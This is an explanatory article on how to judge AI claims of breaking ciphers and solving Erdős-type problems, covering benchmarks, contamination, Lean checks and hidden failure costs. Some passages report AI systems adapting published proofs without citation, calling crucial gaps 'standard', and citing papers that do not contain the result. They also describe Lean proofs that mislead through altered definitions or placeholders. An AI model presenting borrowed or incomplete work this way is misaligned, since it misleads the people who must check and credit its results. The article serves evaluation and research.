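# AI Code-Breaking and Mathematical Discovery: Judging Whether Results Are New and Whether a Threshold Has Been Crossed

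## What counts as breaking a cipher and as a mathematical discovery

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a cryptographic scheme with less work than its designers say is needed. Until recently, a small community of human specialists did nearly all of it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened form of the most widely used cipher. The company's language model Claude had found both with little human guidance. AI laboratories also announced proofs of long-standing open problems in pure mathematics that year, and in October OpenAI released a catalogue of several hundred manuscripts. Some earlier announcements turned out to concern answers already in print, and specialists are still checking some of the later ones.

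Much of the confusion comes from the words "broken" and "solved". A cryptographer may call a cipher broken even if no existing computer could carry out the attack, and a website may list a problem as open forty years after someone solved it in passing. Judging the claims of 2026 therefore requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Ciphers, signatures and public-key encryption

A cipher uses a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver hold the same key. The standard example is the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES scrambles each 16-byte block of the message by repeating one step, called a round. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds.

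Public-key encryption removes the need for a shared secret. The receiver publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt messages and keeps a second, private key that decrypts them. In a signature scheme, the owner of the private key signs a message, and anybody with the public key can check the signature. A web browser typically uses a signature to confirm that it has reached the genuine site, then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher. Both public-key methods rely on a mathematical operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes, which is reversed by factoring the product. Large quantum computers could solve most of the problems in current use, so designers are working on post-quantum schemes, many of which use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

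### What the attacker may see

An attack can only be judged against a set of rules. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on 191 cryptanalysis tasks, defines the rules as a game, as is usual in the field. A program called the challenger holds the key and answers only the questions that the rules permit. The attacker asks questions, computes, and then submits an answer that either wins or loses the game.

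The threat model specifies which queries an attacker is allowed to make. The weakest attacker sees only ciphertexts. A known-plaintext attacker also has some of the messages that produced them. A chosen-plaintext attacker can repeatedly choose texts and receive their encryptions under a fixed unknown key, which Anthropic describes as the most common assumption for studying ciphers like AES. A chosen-ciphertext attacker can also request decryptions of any ciphertext except the one under attack. These assumptions are deliberately generous because a scheme that withstands a strong attacker also withstands a weaker one. As a result, a published attack may assume access that nobody will ever have.

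Attackers also have different goals. Key recovery is the most damaging, because whoever has the key can do everything its owner can. A forgery produces one false message or signature that passes verification. A distinguishing attack is weaker still. The attacker sees the encryption of one of two texts and, more often than chance would allow, identifies which text it was. Guessing is right half the time, so Fluri and colleagues count such an attack as successful only if it is right at least 17 times out of 20, which guessing achieves about once in a thousand attempts.

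A scheme can also fail because a programmer implemented it wrongly. According to Anthropic, Claude had earlier found such mistakes in several cryptographic libraries. A software update repairs a faulty library, but a flaw in the algorithm affects every correct implementation, and replacing an algorithm built into hardware and protocols can take years.

### Counting strength in bits

NIST defines a scheme as having *S* bits of strength if breaking it takes roughly 2^*S* basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. The smallest AES key has 128 bits, which gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A machine that tries 10^12 keys a second would need 3.4 × 10^26 seconds to try them all. That is about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. On average, the machine would find the right key halfway through, after about 5 × 10^18 years.

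| Operations | Time at 10^12 operations a second |
|---|---|
| 2^40 | about 1 second |
| 2^64 | about 7 months |
| 2^80 | about 38,000 years |
| 2^90 | about 39 million years |
| 2^100 | about 40 billion years |
| 2^128 | about 10^19 years |

In the academic sense, a scheme is broken once somebody finds an attack that takes less computation than the designers claimed any attack would need. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations on a scheme with a claimed strength of 128 bits. The designers' claim is wrong by a factor of about 2^38, but the table shows that the attack puts nobody's data in danger.

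Attacks too large to run are also much harder to check. If an attack runs, a sceptic can pick a fresh secret key and see whether the program finds it. Checking an attack of 2^90 operations means following the argument on paper and auditing the operation count. One "operation" may be a full encryption, a table look-up or something smaller, and changing the unit can erase a modest improvement. NIST defines the strength of post-quantum schemes by comparison with known tasks, such as finding an AES key by search. An attack on the scheme must need at least about as much computing resource as the task on every measure NIST considers relevant, from elementary operations to the size of a quantum circuit. A claimed speed-up of a few hundred times is therefore easier to trust when the attack can be run.

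### Weakened ciphers and growing keys

Full-strength ciphers mostly resist attack, so researchers spend much of their time on round-reduced versions, which apply the scrambling step fewer times. A technique that works on a weakened version may later extend to the full cipher, and the number of rounds that attackers can reach gives some idea of the safety margin. Removing rounds can only weaken a cipher, so progress is easy to rank by the number of rounds attacked.

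The difficulty rises unevenly from round to round, though. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best known attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. On the machine imagined above, going from six rounds to seven lengthens the attack from a second to 40 billion years. Breaking six rounds is therefore little evidence that seven can be broken, and even less that ten can.

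Present-80, an 80-bit-key cipher with 31 rounds designed for small devices, shows how little advantage a theoretical break can give an attacker. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list reaches 29 rounds. It takes about 2^78.9 operations, roughly half the 2^80 needed to try every key. The attacker must first collect about 2^63.9 blocks of data encrypted under the same key, nearly all of the 2^64 possible blocks.

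Public-key schemes come in many key sizes, so attacks on them are also measured by how the work grows as keys grow. This is an attack's asymptotic complexity, while its concrete complexity is the number of operations at a key size people use. Suppose that one method takes 2^*n* steps on a key of *n* bits, and another takes *n*^20. A theorist would call only the second efficient, because it is polynomial and the first is exponential. At 128 bits, however, the polynomial method takes 2^140 steps, which is more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. At 256 bits it takes far fewer steps than the exponential method, 2^160 against 2^256. The two methods take the same number of steps at about 143 bits.

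An attack can also become 256 times faster, which removes eight bits of strength, without any change in its asymptotic complexity. An attack that halves the exponent, like the one on the candidate signature scheme HAWK, is still exponential, but designers must double the key length to recover the lost strength. For AES-128, whose key length is fixed, only the concrete amount of work an attack takes has a clear meaning.

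### Four questions

Judging a claim that an AI has broken a cipher or made a mathematical discovery means asking whether the result is correct, whether it is new, how much of it the model did, and how much it matters. The answers are largely independent. For example, a proof can be fully checked and still repeat a result from forty years earlier. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence into six kinds and insist that strength in one does not make up for a gap in another.

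A mathematical argument can be valid and still answer the wrong question. In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind ran its research system Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were then marked as open on Thomas Bloom's public website cataloguing Erdős's problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of the answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed what Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a different reading of the wording, which often made the problem trivial.

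Judging how much the model did requires knowing who chose the problem, supplied any reference, discarded bad attempts, repaired small errors and wrote the paper. Feng and colleagues use a coarse three-level scale: mainly human work, real collaboration, and work whose core content came from the AI without essential human help. Even at the third level, it is unclear what "the AI" includes, because a language model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and other copies of itself to work with. When Feng and colleagues gave the 13 successful problems to a different scaffold around the same underlying model, it solved eight of them while using about twice the computation.

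They propose a separate scale for importance, ranging from results fit for a student exercise to landmark breakthroughs. By their own rating, four of Aletheia's solutions had negligible novelty and a fifth had minor novelty; none would have been enough for a research paper by itself. In cryptography, importance depends on whether anybody uses the scheme, whether the attack can actually be run, and how much work a repair would take.

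### New in what sense

Novelty needs to be divided into more kinds than the other three. The simplest kind is a new answer to an open question. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described how AI tools had solved one such question, Erdős problem 728, more or less on their own after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody had found the result in the literature, so the answer was new, but the method was familiar from similar proofs of similar results.

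A new route to a known answer is also valuable. Feng and his co-authors on an earlier paper had already calculated a family of constants called eigenweights when a DeepMind model calculated the same family. They preferred the model's argument and replaced their own with it. Aletheia then solved the general case, which they had been unable to settle, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to them. This result combined known tools in a new way and gave a new answer, so these kinds of novelty can overlap.

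A new concept is the rarest kind of discovery. Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published around 1990, tracks how the difference between two plaintexts changes through the rounds of a cipher. It gave attackers a general method that designers have had to plan against ever since. Jiang and colleagues suggest a test that fits such cases: a proposed definition or intermediate result should simplify problems that were not used to produce or score it. This test takes time, so a result cannot pass it on the day it is announced.

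The first kind of novelty depends on knowing which questions are open, and lists are poor evidence for that. "Open" on such a list means that its editor knows of no solution. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 1,105 Erdős problems and marked 685 of them as open (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*). Erdős scattered his problems over many sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them years after they were actually solved. A much-publicised claim of October 2025 also resulted from misreading the label.

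The Aletheia run produced good examples. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowledge of Erdős's question, answers problem 1089. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. Their paper also classifies problem 935 inconsistently, listing it once among the autonomous solutions and once among the rediscoveries. That probably explains why Jiang and colleagues count five seemingly new solutions from the run while the table in Feng and colleagues' paper has four.

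Age is also a weak guide to a problem's difficulty. The Decoder reported Tao's caveat that a problem may have gone unsolved for fifty years because nobody seriously tried it. Similarly, many ciphers have no known attack because they dropped out of a competition in the first round and cryptanalysts lost interest.

### Recall, retrieval and borrowed software

A model can give a correct answer without having discovered it. It may have seen the answer in training, looked it up, or run someone else's program that found it.

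Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or in pages that it can search. Dates offer the best protection against recall from training, because a model cannot recall a paper that appeared after its training data ended. Fluri and colleagues used this principle in a control experiment on AIMer, a Korean post-quantum signature scheme. Cryptanalysts published an efficient attack on its inner function in May 2026, and the disclosed training data of all six models in the experiment ended in January 2026 or earlier. The attacker could observe the function applied to one secret with many different public inputs, and the task was harder with fewer inputs. The published method works with eleven. Four of the six models recovered the secret at some setting, but none did so with fifteen inputs or fewer. All the successful runs used more elementary algebra instead of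 the published method. If a model had been trained on the paper, the paper's distinctive method should have appeared somewhere, and it never did. Fluri and colleagues call this suggestive rather than decisive, which seems right, since a cut-off date cannot exclude older ideas that the new attack drew on.

Transcripts of a model's reasoning can also help show whether it recalled a result or derived it, but only up to a point. On FEAL-4, an old cipher used as a textbook example, Claude models named the famous attack before they had read far into the code. Other cases are less clear. The instructions forbade searching for known attacks, and in a few transcripts Mythos 5, one of the Claude models, noted that a scheme had been broken before but that it had to work from first principles. A derivation written after such a note may still be recalled from training. Feng and colleagues also read through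 Aletheia's reasoning to check that its rediscoveries did not come straight from the published solutions, but they concede that a model could still reproduce something from its training without knowing the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Retrieval by search is easier to establish, because a search leaves a log. It is also useful to mathematicians. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney recalls looking for earlier solutions by hand until he tried ChatGPT, which gave him a reference at once. Credit for the theorem still belongs to whoever proved it. Running the model again without web access shows whether it could have produced the result without searching, although if it succeeds, it may still have recalled the result from its training data.

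Existing software is the least discussed of these, but it matters a great deal in cryptanalysis. General-purpose solvers can search for keys, and public programs can factor large numbers. A model that only installs and runs such a program has shown some engineering skill but has not found a new method. Checking the commands it ran, or repeating the run without the program, will usually show whether the result depended on existing software. The line between using a tool and finding a method is not always clear, because working out how to express a cipher as input for a solver can be most of the problem.

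### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It is a type of program called a proof assistant. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) distinguishes proof assistants from computer algebra systems, which calculate quickly and are correct most of the time, and from automated provers, which look for a proof themselves. With a proof assistant, the user writes both the statement and the proof, though language models can now write them too.

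LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains a very short example, `theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`. Here `one_plus_one` is the theorem's name, the part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` is the proof, an instruction to check that both sides have the same value. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Acceptance is very strong evidence that this exact statement follows from the axioms and library definitions in use, and for a 160-page proof it is better evidence than most refereeing provides.

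People still have to read the statement. According to the Lean reference manual, a check is useful only if the formal statement means what its readers think it means, and lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger "specification risk". In Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook may mean something different. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will rightly accept it. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that confirmed 398 defects by machine, including statements with counterexamples and theorems that were true only because no case satisfied their hypotheses.

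An author can also mislead a referee on purpose. *Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of a guide to checking Lean proofs, describes altering a definition deep in the supporting files, or using lookalike characters, so that the referee mistakes one theorem for another. Cruder gaps occur by accident. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Jiang and colleagues report that some automatic filters have let these placeholders through when a stricter kernel-level check rejected them.

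One remedy is to agree on the target beforehand. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued for official statements of well-known problems, built only on the standard library, and for a tool called Comparator that tests whether a submitted proof proves exactly the official statement. Readers would still have to notice when the Lean files cover only some of the lemmas in an accompanying paper. They would also have to search the literature, because Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem is new.

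Lean, a proof assistant, adds little when an attack can be run on a computer. Fluri and colleagues suggest that proof assistants could allow automatic checking of attacks that cannot be run. The security games would be stated formally so that a model could attack them with a proof. Cryptographers would then have to agree on what counts as one operation in the formal statement.

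## The Erdős problems: published answers mistaken for new ones

### The announcement of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented the results of a literature search as if they were new mathematics. The search was sound. After ChatGPT showed Mehtaab Sawhney a published solution to one of the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website, he contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. According to Scientific American, the two used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more of the problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

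eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes the sequence of social media posts. Sellke accurately wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Most readers would have concluded that the model had written ten new proofs. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's claim.

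Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about that solved the problems. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI had been hoisted by its own "GPTards". Weil deleted his post.

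Sawhney and Sellke's account, published the following month in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, is much more careful. It describes "locating previously published solutions" to ten problems and gives their numbers, so anyone can check. One entry covers only the second part of a two-part problem. The separate list of partial results also has ten entries, one fewer than the posts claimed.

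GPT-5's literature search was still useful. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom started his list in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were solved and which were forgotten. Searching for Erdős's name often fails, because a paper can answer one of his questions without mentioning him. In an extreme case, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. To find such a paper, a searcher has to recognise that a theorem settles a question stated in different terms. This takes some mathematical understanding and saves other people from working on a solved problem, but it does not show that the searcher could have proved the theorem.

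### Google's test on 700 problems

The October claim was about ten successes and included no count of failed searches. Two months later, Google DeepMind's Aletheia attempted every problem that Bloom's site then marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of how Aletheia's 700 answers were narrowed to a handful of new results.

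Aletheia contains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and judges whether they hold. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the verifier rejected 488 of the answers and accepted 212. Human mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant fields, then narrowed the 212 to 27, working quickly and sacrificing some accuracy. A smaller group of specialists examined those 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

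| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the verifier let through | 212 |
| Answers with a definite human verdict | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

The other 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. The team could not have checked all 700 by hand, so some correct answers may be among the 488 that the verifier rejected. On the figures available, Aletheia correctly addressed just under 2 per cent of the problems and produced an apparently new result for about 0.6 per cent.

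Nine of the 13 correct answers were already in print. Aletheia identified the existing solution itself in five cases. In the other four, it wrote out a proof and human auditors later found an earlier published one, so these answers could easily have passed for discoveries. Of the four apparently new answers, two each settle only one part of a problem with several parts, and a third, to problem 652, follows immediately from theorems in the literature. The best is the answer to problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues tentatively call slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and another Gemini system later generalised it into a research paper.

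The number of new results, which at one stage was nine, kept falling while the team wrote the paper. It fell when the team searched the literature more thoroughly, again when outside experts saw the solutions, and once more after publication. Each time, the number fell because earlier work was found, not because a proof was wrong.

Feng and colleagues spent the most time and effort finding out whether an answer was already known and whether it addressed the intended question. They had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved the non-trivial problem stated on the website, which had copied the wording faithfully from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper.

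Checking the proofs also led to some disagreement. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They never resolved the argument, so the paper uses the output of a different run.

The risk of "subconscious plagiarism" makes it more important to search for earlier work, because a model may have learned an argument from a text that retells it rather than from the original. Readers can at least ask a human author where an idea came from. Feng and colleagues conclude that people should always write the papers, since only people can take responsibility for the attributions.

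They also explain why AI systems repeated known results so often, something they rarely see in human work. Many of the solutions were so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. They think it plausible that mathematicians had already found even the remaining new answers, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, but hadn't thought them worth publishing. If so, the count of four reflects which problems people had neglected more than what Aletheia can do.

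### A public record of AI contributions

Claims about Erdős problems multiplied in January 2026, and some repeated the October mistake. Social media briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, with solving problem 333, until the Google team pointed out that the solution was already in the literature. For problem 397, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a Harmonic system that writes proofs in Lean, were used together and produced the same simple counterexample that Aletheia had found in December. People noticed the resemblance to the 2012 Chinese selection test only later.

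Terence Tao had started a public wiki to record AI contributions to the Erdős problems, where outsiders could check whether a claim had held up. Scientific American, drawing on the wiki, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, most of them through literature search.

The wiki sorts its entries by category, because a model can contribute by proving something, finding a paper or translating an existing proof into Lean. A total across all categories is therefore not very informative. When Jiang and colleagues tabulated the wiki in September 2026, using data up to 30 June, they counted distinct problems separately from listed records, since one problem can appear on several rows. They also describe the wiki as an observational register. It records which attempts people chose to make and report, so it can't be used to calculate a success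 rate.

By early February 2026, Feng and colleagues had listed eight problems that language models had apparently solved in full without human help, and two more solved in part. Their co-author Kevin Barreto was partly responsible for four of the eight, including problem 728, and he stressed that the arguments closely followed earlier human ones. Three appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. An earlier solution was found for another of the eight, problem 281, but the model's proof was different, so it counts as a new proof of a known result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard the January results as low-hanging fruit.

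That description was out of date by May. Physics World reported that a language model had solved a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for 60 years. They had approached it through probability theory, as Erdős had, but the model used a different method and produced a correct proof less than a page long. Within weeks, OpenAI announced a result on one of the best-known problems on the list.

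### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

A grid gives more pairs if the unit distance is longer than the spacing between neighbouring points. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each interior point of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1 and gives about 8*n* pairs. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways as the grid grows, and obtained *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The added term in the exponent slowly shrinks towards zero, so the count grows only slightly faster than *n*.

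Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the maximum is at most *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as *n* grows. Nobody proved this, and the best upper limit, which dates from 1984 and is of order *n*^(4/3), did not rule out a substantially better arrangement.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works. Because δ stays fixed while Erdős's extra term shrinks, the new bound exceeds the old one when *n* is large enough. If *C* were 1, *n* would need more than 10^30 digits. The result changes what mathematicians know about how the number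 of pairs grows, but it would not help with arranging a million points.

The construction starts from the familiar idea of treating the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers factor into primes, and their factorisations explain why some whole numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, called algebraic number fields, whose additional symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. It uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable fields exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to distances in the plane.

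Mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI selected and published the comments that accompanied the announcement, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but other specialists can read the proof themselves. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), described it as the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

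Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, contributed to the companion paper. He asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that constructions from number theory are more useful in this part of geometry than people had suspected. In the previous section's terms, the answer to the problem and the combination of tools are new, but the tools are not.

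There is less evidence about how the model found the proof. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company released a shortened version of the model's reasoning. It says it tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one, but does not say how many problems there were or how many the model failed to solve. Readers can be confident that the conjecture is false, but they cannot tell how often the model solves such problems.

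### First Proof: questions with unpublished answers

Researchers can measure an AI's success rate without the risk that it finds a published answer by using questions whose answers exist only in mathematicians' private notes. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten such questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less and had never posted the answer or presented it in a talk. They uploaded the answers in encrypted form and promised to release them about a week later.

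Models could search the internet freely, since no search would turn up the proofs. The questions were narrower than a typical research project. Many were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger papers, and Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledged that finding the right lemma can be much of the work. They tested about 20 candidate questions on commercial models beforehand and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer that they had missed. In these tests, which gave models one attempt at each question, the best public models struggled with many of the questions.

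The first round had no formal grading and no rules about human help. The companies reported results from internal systems, which far outperformed their public models according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Outsiders could do little to check how the companies had obtained these results. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some submitted proofs nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases nobody could tell how much the mathematicians had coaxed the AI. The February results are therefore weak evidence of what the systems could do alone.

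For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds that academic teams built around publicly available models. Each system received ten new problems at once, had 24 hours and could not ask for help. The contributors had agreed to discuss their problems with AI systems only under an arrangement that prevented the provider from keeping the data.

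Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced each one. Two or three referees read each solution as they would a journal submission. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. For two others, the systems found an approach that might work after substantial human effort. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. The total of seven combines the results of all four systems, and Scientific American credits the best one with six or seven basically correct answers.

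The referees also found that even when a proof is withheld, systems can adapt a similar one that has been published. Problem 2 was analogous to one that its contributor had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, and several solutions used the earlier paper's terms and even its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism. This is stronger evidence of borrowing than Feng and colleagues had for Aletheia, because the earlier paper's wording appears in the solutions. On problem 5, however, one system impressed the referees with an approach different from the contributor's.

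Solutions also often covered routine steps in great detail and difficult ones only briefly. Some called a crucial claim "standard", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. The dispute over Aletheia's answer to problem 1051 was about a similar phrase. A referee who trusts the careful passages may miss the gap, so these proofs take longer to check than their length suggests.

The amount of computation also affected the results. During selection in April, the contributors tried the ten problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none. The test itself allowed 24 hours, included the stronger ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and let the academic scaffolds call a model many times. Abouzaid and colleagues found that scaffolds could improve the mathematics, but at substantial expense. The rise in score from zero in April to seven in June may therefore be due more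 to additional time and money than to a change in the underlying models.

### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof guarantees that every problem has a solution, but experts must referee the answers from each new system. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead uses open problems and checks the answers with Lean. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 problems, from the 652 that his website listed as open. He had criticised using the full list as a benchmark because it mixes famous questions with obscure ones that routine methods can solve. For this test, he chose only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

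An earlier experiment shows why selection matters. Another team ran an AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in a public Lean library, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously settled only four of those problems. The others involved variants, single parts of a problem or a disputed reading of the word "density".

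In the new benchmark, each model had to prove a conjecture or its negation in Lean. It had no internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 and use software for calculation. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, its costs reached $300 or it had worked for 72 hours. Comparator then checked the submission against the official statement and rejected any proof that used forbidden assumptions.

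The label "open" is better evidence for these problems than it was for the ten in October 2025, because specialists had studied most of these intensively for several decades. The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low, since a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while formalising a standard theorem that Lean's library lacks.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models in September 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

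OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending against the budget at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. In the same run, Astra disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the real prices and excluded the disproof from the score because it was over budget. The correction is imperfect because Astra had planned its spending using a display that overstated its remaining budget.

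They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different configurations. Over all attempts, it resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

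These are substantial results. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. It asks how small the largest member of a set of *n* positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different sum. Powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and its largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra's proof shows that this is false, because for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*. The best previous construction had only brought the largest member down to about 22 per cent of 2^*n*.

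Problem 74 concerns infinite networks in which every finite piece, after a few links are removed, can be coloured with two colours so that linked points differ. The number of links that may be removed can grow with the size of the piece, but as slowly as one likes. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slow the growth, some such networks would still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the growth is slow enough.

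It is still unclear how original these proofs are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to recognise a new idea. After a first look, they think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, while the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. Human mathematicians still have to write papers that explain the proofs properly.

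### Counting failures and costs

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said of most claims of this kind that "successes are announced and failures are not." The companies also often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the help people gave. In their paper on the Gemini study, Feng and colleagues say they reported their failure figures prominently on Tao's advice. They add that claims about AI accelerating mathematics usually ignore the hours people spend checking wrong proofs and searching for earlier work. In their own study, most of the answers they could grade were fundamentally flawed, even after the verifier's filtering.

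The Astra experiments show how much a report can understate the cost by leaving out failed attempts. Someone who reported only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully say that five important conjectures had cost less than $1,600 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The 14 successful ones account for about $4,600 of that, or 2 per cent, and most of the rest went on failures, including 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures that Astra never resolved.

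The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of its two counted successes. Over all attempts, the average was at least $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. This average is only a rough measure of the cost of mathematical discovery, because some later attempts repeated problems that Astra had already solved, and the budgets varied. Still, the extra money bought little. The later attempts added only problems 548 and 571, since the benchmark run had already disproved problem 1, though over budget.

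Leaving out the budget can also make a model look weaker than it is. Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, and both successes cost more than $300. The benchmark's rules count them as failures, so a report that gave only the score of two out of 68 would have omitted them. Working out a success rate for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would also require the number of problems attempted and the money spent on each.

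## CryptanalysisBench: testing models on broken and unbroken schemes

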